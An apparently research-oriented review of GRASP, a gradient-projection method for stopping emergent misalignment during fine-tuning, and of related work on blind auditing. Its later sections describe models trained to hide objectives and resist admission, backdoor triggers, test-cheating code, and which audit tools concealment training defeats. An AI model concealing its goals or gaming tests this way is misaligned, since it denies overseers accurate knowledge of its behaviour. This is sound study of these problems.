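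Gilligan-Lee and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. *How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?* (2026) finds that Adam, on which AdamW is based, behaves much like a method that keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. Adam's first step does keep only the signs. Taking the signs of *u*ₛ*v*ₛᵀ still leaves one pair of directions, but changes the pair. If the entries of *u*ₛ and *v*ₛ follow a normal distribution, each direction has a cosine of about 0.80 with its signed version, and the product of the two cosines is about 0.64. A single signed step can therefore distort a direction even when the gradient contains only the factor. Over many noisy steps, the signs vary and their average can come closer to the original direction.

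Some newer optimisers could remove the gap from the weight update entirely. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) derives a limiting case in which each step keeps the gradient's singular vectors but sets every singular value to 1. A factor of strength 5 and a task mode of strength 0.2 would then contribute equally to that step. The final update could still have a gap if some directions recur more consistently than others across steps, but the size of the gap would no longer reflect the factor's strength.

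AdamW and LoRA also prevent the gradient correction from being exact. Even with plain gradient descent, using the corrected gradient to train *A* and *B* can move their product along the forbidden pair. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues measured the share of each update's norm that lay along *uv*ᵀ. On the medical dataset, the average share fell from 0.718 after ordinary fine-tuning to 0.015 with GRASP, and the share with GRASP was below 0.07 for all 196 weight matrices. The correction therefore left little of the update along the chosen pair, but the measurement doesn't show whether the factor moved to nearby directions.

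### What else can fill the top direction

Even a harmless, uninteresting property of the data can push every example the same way. For example, all the answers might use the same chat format or begin with the same phrase. If the base model gives that format a low probability, the format satisfies the consistency and surprise assumptions as well as a malicious persona does. The theorem would then correctly recover the format, which is formally an unintended factor but not the one a developer is worried about. This is a practical concern because Li and colleagues found that misalignment directions depend heavily on format.

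A gap in the singular values may not indicate a confound. *MultiLoRA* (2023) found that the largest singular values dominate the updates of ordinary LoRA fine-tunes for general tasks. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) examined the complete fine-tuned weight matrices and found that LoRA adds strong singular vectors unlike any in the base model, while full fine-tuning does not. Part of an apparent dominant factor may therefore come from how LoRA trains. A useful control would be to compare the gap with that of a model fine-tuned on good medical advice in the same format.

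LoRA rank may affect the factor itself. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), raising the rank from 1 to 64 reduced the broad misalignment of a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code almost to zero, even though the model wrote more insecure code. Full fine-tuning gave a similar result. With less capacity, the model apparently learned the persona instead of some of the task. GRASP's theorem has no term for LoRA rank, so a spectrum measured at one rank may be a poor guide to another rank.

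Rank-1 adapters have only one pair of directions, so there is no need to choose among them. Researchers have used these adapters to study emergent misalignment, and Gilligan-Lee and colleagues cite this work in support of the consistency assumption. But *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) points out that a single pair must encode everything the model learns, so it mixes several meanings. Earlier work linked a sudden rotation of the writing direction to the onset of misalignment. According to the TopKLoRA paper, this rotation also occurs in training on harmless data, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found no correlation between the rotation and misalignment scores.

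*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) found that single directions learned during harmless training on reasoning responded to the word "Wait", to single-letter variables in mathematics and to the numbering of positions in molecules. The paper selected these examples because they were easy to interpret, so they show that fine-tuning can produce a direction specific to a surface pattern, but not how common such directions are.

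Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, provide the best evidence that singular vectors can carry specific learned behaviours. They took the 20 strongest writing directions from the updates of two weight matrices in each layer. They recorded how closely activations on ordinary chats aligned with each direction, and flagged any prompt or answer whose alignment fell outside the range seen in those chats. They tested this on models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model comply with harmful requests. In eight of nine setups, the method flagged at least 93% of triggered completions, with false-positive rates below 1%. In the ninth it flagged 67%, which they attribute to trigger words that also appeared in the ordinary chats.

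In one of these models, a direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so keeping only the strongest direction can discard an important behaviour. This result doesn't contradict GRASP's theorem, because the trigger appears in only some of the training data.

Their method could also help name what GRASP finds. For three popular chat models, they collected the conversations that scored highest and lowest along each direction and had GPT-5.1 summarise what those conversations had in common. 26 of Qwen's descriptions mentioned emoji, compared with only one or two for the other models. In a test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of suitable answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. But between 47% and 67% of each model's descriptions contained the word "multilingual", so many directions seem to reflect language, at least on the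 conversations they used. Someone who read only the top direction might learn little about a subtler bias.

### Simple tasks and unsurprising biases

Suppose the urgent-email classifier's task has only one mode, and the intended rule and the Monday rule read from different directions but both write along "urgent". Let urgency be the reading direction (1, 0), let "Monday" be (0, 1), and let the two push equally hard. The update then has a single piece, with the reading direction (0.71, 0.71). Every other singular value is zero, so the gap is clear, but the top direction is an equal blend of the task and the confound, and removing it would interfere with both.

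Gilligan-Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the complexity assumption is the most demanding of the three. They chose datasets that cover many subjects (the medical one includes blood donation, surgery and mental health), but varied subjects don't guarantee varied gradient directions. If every bad medical answer requires the same change, such as leaving out a warning, the subjects could share one strong mode. A developer can't verify the assumption from the update's spectrum alone, because the spectrum doesn't show which pieces belong to the task.

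A bias that the base model already has may be hard to detect from the weight update. If the model expects nurses to be women, fine-tuning on biographies of female nurses does little to strengthen that association, so the confound may be weak in the update. The fine-tuned model could still rely on gender through the existing association. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues make the same point about an educational persona, which a model may already expect in teaching material. In such cases the surprise assumption fails, and their theorem gives no guarantee about the top direction. GRASP is therefore suited to finding reliance that fine-tuning created, and a clean result doesn't rule out inherited biases.

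Zhong and Raghunathan found something consistent with this in OLMo, whose training data is public. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the samples they checked, but none of the descriptions of OLMo's directions mentioned politics. They suggest that the mere presence of such data may not have changed the model's behaviour. Alternatively, the descriptions may have missed the change.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tests more directly how much of the gradient reflects intent. He trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code, and separately on the same code framed as teaching material, and compared how far the first optimiser step in each case moved the model towards misaligned answers on unrelated questions. The insecure-code step moved it further on 69% of the groups of questions, but the difference was only about 7% of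 the effect that the two steps shared. A first step on harmless chat data pointed slightly more towards misaligned answers than the insecure-code step did. Malicious intent therefore affects the gradient from the start, but on this measure other properties of the data matter far more. The measure doesn't give the factor's share of the whole update, so it can't refute the surprise assumption, but it makes the assumption harder to take for granted.

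### Constraining gradients in another experiment

Nadaf also tested a gradient projection similar to GRASP's, but found the persona differently. He had the unmodified model read identical answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, and used the differences in its activations to define a four-dimensional persona space. Projecting this space out of the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but it also eliminated the bad advice that the data was meant to teach. Projecting the same space out of the weight gradients instead barely changed the rate of misaligned answers, which was 26.6% with the projection and 26.7% without it.

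This result supports taking the directions from the weight update, as GRASP does, because it shows that a direction that works in the activations can be the wrong one to remove from a gradient. Nadaf found that these activation directions, when carried over to the weights, overlapped with the direction of misalignment about as much as chance would predict. The failure therefore does not count against GRASP, even though the persona component made up only 0.3% of the weight change in models trained on bad advice.

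Nadaf built an eight-dimensional space from the updates of three misaligned models and prevented a new fine-tune from writing into it, but the effect was small. The log-probability advantage of misaligned answers over aligned ones fell by 0.54, against 0.15 for a random space of the same size. Under his preferred grouping of the questions, the reduction was just short of significance at the 0.05 level (*p* = 0.052). The share of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, and the model became much less able to portray a bad character on request. GRASP instead takes its directions from a fine-tune on the same dataset and blocks only one pair of reading and writing directions in each matrix, so Nadaf's result is a reason for caution about GRASP but not a failed replication of it.

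## Three tests of the weight-update method

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested GRASP on three datasets, each with a factor they already suspected: malice in insecure code, harmfulness in bad medical advice, and a right-leaning slant in financial posts from Reddit. For each, they fine-tuned a model normally, took the strongest pair of directions from every weight update, and fine-tuned again with those pairs blocked. They then measured how much of the unwanted behaviour remained and how well the model did its task.

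| | Insecure code | Medical advice | Financial posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| Training examples | 6,000 | 7,049 | 3,407 |
| Passes through the data with GRASP | 2 or 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Test for the unwanted factor | 800 answers to 8 general questions | The same | 600 continuations of political prompts |
| Test of the task | 1,000 coding prompts | 150 medical answers | 150 financial answers |

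### Insecure code

A judge model scored each of the 800 answers for alignment and coherence. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues counted the misaligned answers in two ways. The strict count requires an alignment score below 30 out of 100 and a coherence score of at least 50. The loose count drops the coherence requirement and doesn't filter out answers written as code.

They compared GRASP with the published results for CAFT and with a version of GRASP that uses labels to find its direction. For the labelled version, a judge sorted the fine-tuned model's answers into aligned and misaligned, and the direction was the difference between the average activations of the two sets. They then blocked that direction in the gradients, as GRASP does with the direction it finds without labels.

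| | Misaligned (strict) | Misaligned (loose) | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | not given | not given | 39.9% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | not given | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse features | 2.4% | not given | 87.3% |
| Labelled direction, 1 pass | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| Labelled direction, 2 passes | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
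| GRASP, 3 passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

With three passes, GRASP eliminated misaligned answers on both measures and kept 97% of what plain fine-tuning had added to the task score. No other method in the table comes close to matching both results. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) describes a separate evaluation of several methods that act during training. None of them fully preserved the narrow bad behaviour while preventing the broad kind. GRASP doesn't fully do so either, but it falls only 1.6 points short on the task.

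The loose count fell from about 473 answers to none, far too large a drop to be chance. But at most 32 of the original answers were misaligned on the strict count, so most of the answers GRASP eliminated were incoherent. Some may have been code written in reply to ordinary questions, since the loose count doesn't filter those out. If so, the blocked directions may partly represent a tendency to answer everything in code rather than misalignment. Sorting the 473 answers by type would help settle this.

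GRASP may also have shown less misalignment because it had learned less of the task. After two passes, its task score was 86.2%, compared with 93.6% for the labelled version, so blocking the top pair slowed learning. The comparison doesn't include a plain fine-tune stopped at 86.2%, which might also have shown less misalignment than one that had reached 93.9%. The three-pass result makes this explanation less likely, because GRASP's task score rose by six points and misalignment stayed at zero.

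The amount of plain fine-tuning is unclear. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report 750 steps, which they describe as about two passes over the training data, but at the stated 32 examples per step it would be four.

The labelled direction worked well for one pass, but misalignment returned on the second. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that the model found new directions along which to encode the persona, and conclude that the unsupervised direction is at least as informative as the labelled one. Alternatively, the labelled direction may have failed on the second pass because it came from activations, and such directions can be the wrong ones to remove from gradients, as in Nadaf's experiment. GRASP may therefore do better because it takes its directions from the weights, whether or not those directions represent the persona more accurately.

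### Bad medical advice

Turner and colleagues released the medical dataset in 2025 to study emergent misalignment in smaller models. It contains 7,049 conversations, generated by GPT-4o, in which an assistant gives subtly wrong medical advice in a friendly, confident tone.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues measured adherence rather than accuracy, because a model that learned the task perfectly would give wrong answers. They had GPT-4o score, from 0 to 5, how closely the model's answers to medical questions followed the instructions used to generate the dataset. They wanted a model that still gave subtly bad medical advice but behaved normally on other subjects.

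The baselines in this test use GRASP's writing directions but ablate them from the activations, either during a second fine-tune or only at inference.

| | Misaligned (strict) | Misaligned (loose) | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.28 |
| Ablation during fine-tuning | 1.3% | 1.1% | 2.85 |
| Ablation when answering | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.18 |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 0.6% | 2.28 |

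These percentages represent very few answers, since 2.7% of 800 is about 21 and 0.5% is 4. If the answers were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 500 comparisons, so GRASP probably did reduce misalignment. But chance could easily produce the difference between GRASP's 4 misaligned answers and the roughly 10 from ablation during fine-tuning. Ablation during fine-tuning also had the better adherence score, so the table doesn't show that GRASP offers the best trade-off.

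The results don't include a score for the base model, so equal adherence is hard to interpret. Plain fine-tuning reached only 2.28 out of 5. If the base model would have scored 2.0 for its friendly tone, neither fine-tuned model had learned much of the task, and GRASP had little to preserve.

The results of ablating the direction as the finished model answers raise a more serious doubt about what the direction represents. Adherence fell by almost half, the model engaged with only 33% of the medical prompts, and it refused to answer 65 of the 800 general questions, compared with 10 for GRASP. Removing only the misaligned persona should have left the medical answers much the same, so the direction may also carry part of the medical task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute the damage to ablation suppressing both together. Ablation may also have removed something the base model needed for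 ordinary conversation, which is their argument for correcting gradients instead.

The test also doesn't clearly separate the task from the confound, because bad advice counts as the task when the question is medical and as the unwanted factor otherwise. If a single persona produced both, blocking it should have reduced both, but adherence didn't change. The model may have learned bad medical advice through other directions during the second fine-tune, or the adherence score may mostly reflect tone. Scoring tone and medical error separately would distinguish these two explanations.

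### A right-leaning slant in financial posts

The third dataset is the only one that people wrote. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues started with an open collection of 250,000 documents from 43 Reddit forums. They don't name it, but the description matches *reddit_finance_43_250k*, a set of post-and-comment pairs from forums on finance, investing and cryptocurrency. Its maker kept highly rated text posts, combined each with its top three comments, and selected the final pairs by score.

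Gilligan-Lee and colleagues filtered the collection to 16,358 documents and had GPT-4o classify the political lean of each. They trained on all 2,385 documents classified as right-leaning and 1,022 neutral ones, so the training set was 70% right-leaning. Because of the neutral documents, the training set doesn't satisfy GRASP's assumption that the factor is present in every example. However, the proof depends mainly on the average push being strong, and a factor present in 70% of the data could still provide that.

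They tested for drift by having the models continue prompts on subjects such as healthcare, immigration and gun control. GPT-4o classified each continuation as right, left, neutral or mixed, according to whether it contained any framing from either side. Right scored 1, left scored 0, and neutral or mixed scored 0.5. The baselines were the same two kinds of ablation as in the medical test.

| | Political score | Change from base model | Financial content (0–5) |
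|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.336 | 0 | 1.69 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.473 | +0.137 | 0.77 |
| Ablation during fine-tuning | 0.459 | +0.123 | 0.87 |
| Ablation when answering | 0.416 | +0.080 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.397 | +0.061 | 0.99 |

GRASP reduced the drift by 55%. The paper's name for the score, the probability of a right-leaning response, is misleading because a model that wrote only neutral text would score 0.5. The base model leaned left by this measure, and plain fine-tuning brought it close to the middle. A rise of 0.137 could mean that 13.7% of the continuations changed from left to right, or that 27.4% changed from left to neutral and none became right-leaning. Reporting the four categories separately would show which change occurred.

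At least some of the drift was real, as a single example shows. Given a sentence about the proper role of government to continue, the plain fine-tune produced a claim that some legislators were trying to force Americans into socialism. The GRASP model's continuation was about protecting people from those who hold power, including the state, and contained no such accusation.

The financial scores are a bigger problem. Fine-tuning was supposed to teach the model about finance, but it more than halved the content score, from 1.69 to 0.77. GRASP raised it to 0.99, recovering about a quarter of the loss. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues take this improvement as evidence that GRASP removes the correlation while leaving the task intact. But by this measure the dataset had taught the model nothing useful about finance, so there was no gain to preserve.

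Weakening the fine-tuning would move both scores in the same directions as GRASP did. Halving every weight update, for example, would probably lower the political score back towards 0.336 and raise the content score towards 1.69. We could test whether GRASP does anything more selective by scaling the updates down until the drift was 0.061, then comparing the content score with GRASP's.

The blocked directions may also have represented how people write on Reddit. Only 70% of the documents had the slant, but all of them were Reddit posts, and an assistant trained to answer politely would give that style low probability. Under GRASP's assumptions, the style is at least as good a candidate for the top direction as politics. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues cite the casual style as a reason content improved, and their judge scored style and content in the same call. They used the style score only as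 a diagnostic, but it could help determine what the top direction represents. If GRASP restored the base model's style more fully than its politics, that direction would be mostly about style.

A balanced training set would be an even better check. The same 16,358 documents could supply 3,407 with no overall slant, if the classifier had marked enough of them as neutral or left-leaning. Any drift after training on those would come from Reddit text or from fine-tuning in general.

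### How short the training was

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues trained both small models for a single pass, with 32 examples per step, which took about 220 steps for the medical data and 107 for the financial data. The learning rate rose for the first 100 steps in both cases, so the financial model trained for only about seven steps after the rate peaked.

Such short training fits the theory's treatment of the weight update as a sum of gradients computed at the base model, but it also makes the tests easier to pass. In the insecure-code test, the labelled direction seemed to work after one training pass but failed after two, so a single pass can't show whether the small models would have relearned the factor along other directions. Only the insecure-code experiment tests GRASP for this relearning.

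### The spectra

GRASP relies on the factor having a larger singular value than any part of the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report how much of each update's variance the top pair accounts for:

$$
\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\cdots+\sigma_r^2}
$$

where *r* is the LoRA rank, which was 16 in both small-model tests. The average share was 60.2% for the medical data and 63.4% for the political data. They don't give a spectrum for the insecure-code model, where GRASP had its best results.

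These shares add little to the singular value ratios reported earlier. If the first value is 2.3 times the second, and each later value is 1.2 times the next, the share is 62%. Individual matrices also vary a lot around the averages. In one matrix in the middle of the medical model, the first value was seven times the second, so the theorem's conditions may hold much better in some matrices than in others.

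Gilligan-Lee and colleagues interpret the spectrum as one dominant persona followed by a smooth tail that represents the task. But ordinary LoRA fine-tuning also produces dominant singular vectors, and *MultiLoRA* attributes this to LoRA's design. The stable rank is the inverse of the top pair's share. It is 1 when a single pair accounts for everything and *r* when all the pairs are equally strong. A share of 60% gives a stable rank of about 1.7. *PoLAR* (2025) found that the stable rank of LoRA updates often collapses in normal training, and introduced an adapter to prevent this.

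The optimiser may also contribute. *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature* (2026) measured individual training steps on a plain text-generation task. AdamW, which Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also used, produced steps with a low stable rank, while the steps from another optimiser, Muon, were spread over more directions.

Zhong and Raghunathan cite a 2024 study of safety fine-tuning in which activations changed most along the top singular vectors of the weight update. The developers meant to teach safety, so a large singular value in that study did not indicate a mistake.

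Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also argue from the insecure-code result that the top pair didn't represent the task, because blocking it would then have destroyed the model's performance, and the model kept nearly all of it. However, their own theory spreads the task over many directions, so the model would keep most of its performance even if the top pair were one of the task's modes. The fall in misalignment is better evidence, because blocking a task mode unrelated to misalignment shouldn't cause it.

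### Did GRASP recover the factors?

The evidence that GRASP found the right directions is mostly indirect, because it comes from showing that blocking them reduced the behaviour the experimenters had expected the factor to cause. This is useful evidence of a causal connection, and it may be enough for a developer who only wants a safer model. But blocking many other directions could also reduce that behaviour, including one that represents the chat format or one that speeds up all learning.

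In the insecure-code experiment, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues had both a labelled direction and GRASP's direction, so they could have tested recovery more directly by reporting the cosine similarity between the two. A cosine of 0.9 would be good evidence of recovery, but a low one would be harder to interpret because the labelled direction itself performed poorly.

For the political test, the researchers measured how well GRASP's direction separated 100 left-leaning from 100 right-leaning documents, and used the results to choose the ten best of the model's 28 layers for the two ablation baselines. These AUROC values are even closer to a recovery score, since they would show how well the direction tracks political slant, at least in the chosen layers, but the paper doesn't report them. Choosing layers this way also means the baselines used bias labels, although the results table lists their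 directions as unsupervised. GRASP needs no such choice because it blocks directions in every layer. Since the baselines act on only ten, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correcting gradients instead of activations.

None of the three experiments includes a control fine-tune without the confound, such as one on good medical advice or on insecure code framed as teaching material. If the top directions from such a control closely matched the ones GRASP found, both sets would probably represent the format or subject of the training data rather than the confound.

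They also don't compare GRASP with blocking some other direction. A random pair would be too weak a comparison because it would contain almost none of the gradient. The second-strongest pair would be fairer. If blocking it also eliminated most of the misalignment, there would be no particular reason to identify the top pair as the persona.

The reverse experiment would add only the top piece of each update to the base model. If the theory is right, this should produce the persona without much of the task. Nadaf tried something similar by training a model with only the part of the gradient that lay inside his own persona space. The model gave misaligned answers 11.5% of the time and learned roughly half of the narrow behaviour, so that space contained some of both the persona and the task.

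The paper gives a single figure for each result and reports no repeated training runs or uncertainty intervals. A large number of answers can make such figures look more precise than they are, because answers to the same question tend to be alike. Nadaf measured a misalignment rate of 27.7% from 2,100 answers over three training runs. If those answers were independent, the 95% interval would extend about two percentage points either side. His interval, which accounts for the grouping by question, ran from 21.3% to 34.6%. The rate was zero for some questions and nearly half for others. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues drew their 800 answers from only eight questions, so one question could account for most of the 21 misaligned medical answers.

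In every test, the experimenters knew which factor to measure. GRASP found its directions without that knowledge, but the experimenters needed it to tell whether the method had worked. A developer who ran GRASP on a new dataset would get a set of vectors and a retrained model, with no indication of which behaviour had changed. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues didn't test whether someone could work out from the vectors that the problem was malice or politics.

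### A shortcut in the weaker directions

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about where confounds lie. They fully fine-tuned three models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on four classification datasets, including MNLI and CivilComments. They then kept only the strongest singular directions of each weight update and did no further training.

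If the shortcut were in the top direction, keeping only the strongest directions should have preserved it. But the accuracy gap between the majority and minority groups shrank by 23% to 68% across all models and datasets, while overall accuracy fell by less than two points. The abstract reports a reduction of up to fivefold on CivilComments, but a 68% reduction is only about threefold. The best results came from keeping only 5 to 20% of the directions. Keeping the weakest directions, or a random selection, gave a worse trade-off between the gap and overall accuracy, so the order of the singular values matters. In these models, discarding the weaker directions reduced the shortcut more than it harmed the task.

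Sun and Troitskii ran each experiment with three random seeds, so their results are more reliable than those from a single run. But they chose how many directions to keep by measuring the gap, which requires bias labels, so their description of the method as label-free applies only to the truncation. They acknowledge that discarding most of an update moves the model back towards the base model, and that this may explain part of the improvement.

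The two sets of results may be compatible. A comment that mentions a religion is only somewhat more likely to be toxic, and a pretrained model probably knows this association already. Such a factor pushes the weights only weakly and inconsistently, so GRASP's theorem doesn't predict that it will come first. A persona present in every example fits the theorem better. The training methods also differ. Sun and Troitskii found that LoRA models trained on CivilComments had nearly the same gap as the fully fine-tuned model whatever their rank, and concluded that LoRA mixes the task and the shortcut in the same few directions.

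One of their experiments is harder to reconcile with GRASP. They added a marker to every negative film review and to no positive ones. The smallest model could already classify reviews, so this perfectly consistent marker was the main new thing to learn, which is close to the situation GRASP is designed for. After fine-tuning, accuracy on a balanced test was about 51%, but it rose towards the base model's 87% as they discarded more of the weaker directions. If the shortcut had been confined to the top direction, discarding the others would have left it in place.

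Full fine-tuning may have spread the shortcut over many directions, whereas LoRA would have concentrated it. Running GRASP on the same marked reviews would test this. The experimenters could compute a reference direction by adding the marker to a review and recording how the activations change, then compare it with the top singular vector at each layer. This comparison would directly measure how well the singular vector recovers the shortcut's direction, which the three GRASP experiments don't measure.

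## Audits in which the investigators did not know the factor

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues measured malice, harmfulness and political slant because they already suspected them. In a blind audit, the investigators receive a model and must find out what is unusual about it. They need a clue, then a hypothesis that describes the problem correctly, then a test that confirms it. A tool can be good at supplying clues without leading them to the right hypothesis.

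### A hidden objective and four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in a reward model and to conceal this objective. They then asked four teams of researchers who didn't know the objective to find it. Three teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

The teams had to notice odd behaviour and then work out the objective that explained it. Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapter, applied to a similar model, reported some of that model's behaviours but never the objective behind them. The audit suggests that people can infer the objective, at least when they know there is something to find.

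One model and four teams are very little evidence, though. Even if the teams were typical of auditors, the 95% interval for auditors' success rate would run from 19% to 99%. The same teams can't repeat the exercise either, because they now know the answer. How much access auditors have to a model also seems to matter. In another auditing game, which Taylor and colleagues ran in 2025, access to the models' outputs alone wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

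### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with a language-model agent, which can start each audit afresh. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. These behaviours included flattering every user, expressing scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific legislation, and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests.

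The versions differ in how the model learned the behaviour and how it learned to hide it. The experimenters trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 synthetic documents about a fictional model, PRISM-4, whose evaluators had observed the behaviour. During the audits, every model had instructions identifying it as PRISM-4. To teach concealment, the experimenters collected answers in which the models admitted to the behaviour and rewrote them to remove the admission. They trained some models to imitate the rewritten answers and others with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also pushes a model away from the original admissions. The KTO models were harder to audit. Both methods included more demonstrations of the behaviour so that the models would keep it while learning to hide it.

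The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could talk to the target and set the target's instructions, and in most configurations it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if another language model judged that at least one guess described the planted behaviour. With 16 runs per model, each figure in the table comes from 896 runs.

| What the agent had | Success rate |
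|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts in bulk | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts in bulk | 53.2% |
| Continuing a forced opening, with prompts in bulk | 51.6% |
| Summaries of earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools make the model produce text outside its usual role as an assistant, where its training to conceal the behaviour may have less effect. They do not examine the model's internals. "In bulk" means that a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, its success rate was only 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than with conversation alone.

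Shenoy and colleagues' adapter did about as well on this benchmark as the best tool here. Sheshadri and colleagues retrained some of the models after finding a fault in them, so the two sets of results may come from different versions of the models.

Five other tools, including sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and two kinds of steering, read or alter the target's activations. On document-trained models without KTO, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the corresponding conversation-trained models they made almost no difference (34.4% against 33.5%), and on models trained with KTO the agent's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 points lower with them than with conversation alone. The models that combined conversation training with KTO were the hardest to audit, and no tool of any kind improved on conversation alone by more than 2.1 points for these models.

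### From a clue to the right hypothesis

Internal features sometimes provided the missing clue. With conversation alone, the agent recognised one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it did so in 8, because it saw features for AI governance and criticism of government and then asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. But it found the bias in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with two of the bulk-prompting tools, so sparse features weren't the best way to find even this behaviour.

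In other cases the agent had a good clue but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. The agent had sparse autoencoder features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but it asked generic questions about puzzles and coding instead of checking for this kind of cheating. Another model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The agent had summaries that described this directly, but still called it sycophancy.

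Some tools also produced false clues. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those admissions. The summaries of earlier conversations came from Petri, an auditing tool whose default scenarios concentrate on high-stakes sabotage. In half of the runs where the agent read them, it tested ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised otherwise. The summaries helped the agent recognise some behaviours, such as excessive deference to users (41 of 64 runs with them, 17 without), but made it worse at recognising others, such as a strong concern for animal welfare (37 with them, 60 without).

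The scoring hides most false positives. A successful run may contain nine wrong guesses, and since every model has a planted behaviour, the success rate doesn't measure how often the agent would report a problem in a harmless model. An agent that guessed flattery for every model would score well on the flattery models without having found anything. Auditing the unmodified Llama would give a false-positive rate, but Sheshadri and colleagues note that the models may have problems inherited from Llama, so a guess counted as wrong could be true.

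### A fault nobody planted

Sheshadri and colleagues also found an unintended behaviour in the same project. They had a language model scan 11,060 of the investigator's transcripts for behaviours other than the planted ones. The only reproducible finding was that some models, after finishing their answer, went on to invent the user's reply. This happened in 2,240 transcripts, all but five from models trained with KTO.

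That pattern pointed to the KTO data, where an average of 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer, always among the answers that training encouraged. The experimenters corrected the data and retrained the affected models. In 4,000 test responses from the worst-affected model, the share flagged for invented replies fell from 66.3% to 0.6%. Inspection showed that the remaining flags were classifier errors, so 0.6% is also the classifier's false-positive rate on this test.

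The other behaviours the scan flagged were mostly false alarms or very rare. In about 17,000 further responses, none appeared as often as 1% of the time.

The investigators noticed a fault in the outputs, formed a hypothesis about its cause by comparing training methods and reading the data, and confirmed it by removing the cause and training again. They found the cause without using any tool that reads activations. However, the case was favourable because anyone could see the fault in the text, and the models trained without KTO served as controls, which a developer with a single fine-tuned model wouldn't have.

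### Unknown biases in a reward model

Developers train reward models on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. A reward model is meant to predict which answer people would prefer, but it may also learn to favour something incidental, such as length. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) searched for such biases in Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open-weight reward model, without planting any.

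They define a bias by editing answers. For an attribute *A*, language models rewrite answers to create pairs that differ as little as possible except that one has *A*. If *r* is the reward model's score for an answer *y* to prompt *x*, the strength of its preference is

$$
R(A)=\text{average of}\;\left[r(x,y_{\text{with }A})-r(x,y_{\text{without }A})\right]
$$

A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the same pairs, and *J*(*A*) is the share in which it prefers the answer with *A*, counting ties as half. The attribute is a bias if *R*(*A*) is above 0 and *J*(*A*) is below 0.5. Skywork-V2-8B is a Bradley–Terry model, so a score difference of *d* means the higher-scoring answer is better with probability 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵈ). A difference of 0.41 therefore means 60%, and 2.52 means 93%.

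A language model reads several answers to one prompt, sorted by reward, and proposes candidate attributes that go with high scores. Wang and colleagues didn't tell it that they were looking for reward-model biases, because they wanted to avoid a list of the well-known ones. This partly addresses the worry about memorised answers raised by UNMASK's tests on MNLI. Over five rounds, the search edits answers to test each candidate, keeps the more promising candidates and generates variations on them. It tests up to 320 attributes for each of 20 topics.

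After statistical tests on held-out prompts and a manual check, 17 candidates remained, from seven of the topics. Wang and colleagues then committed to evaluating these on prompts they hadn't used before. For 10 of them, the reward model significantly favoured the attribute and the judge clearly disfavoured it. For three others, such as ending with "Hope this helps!", the reward model favoured the attribute but the judge didn't clearly disfavour it. For the remaining four, the reward model's preference for the attribute was not significant. The reward model therefore appeared to rely on 13 of the 17 attributes, including 10 that it shouldn't rely on by the judge's standard. The final test used a stricter threshold than the earlier one, so failing it doesn't prove that a bias is absent.

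The most surprising of the ten is a preference for triple spaces between words in answers to political questions. The table lists the attributes that led to it and the results at each step of the search.

| Attribute | Change in reward | Judge's preference rate |
|---|---|---|
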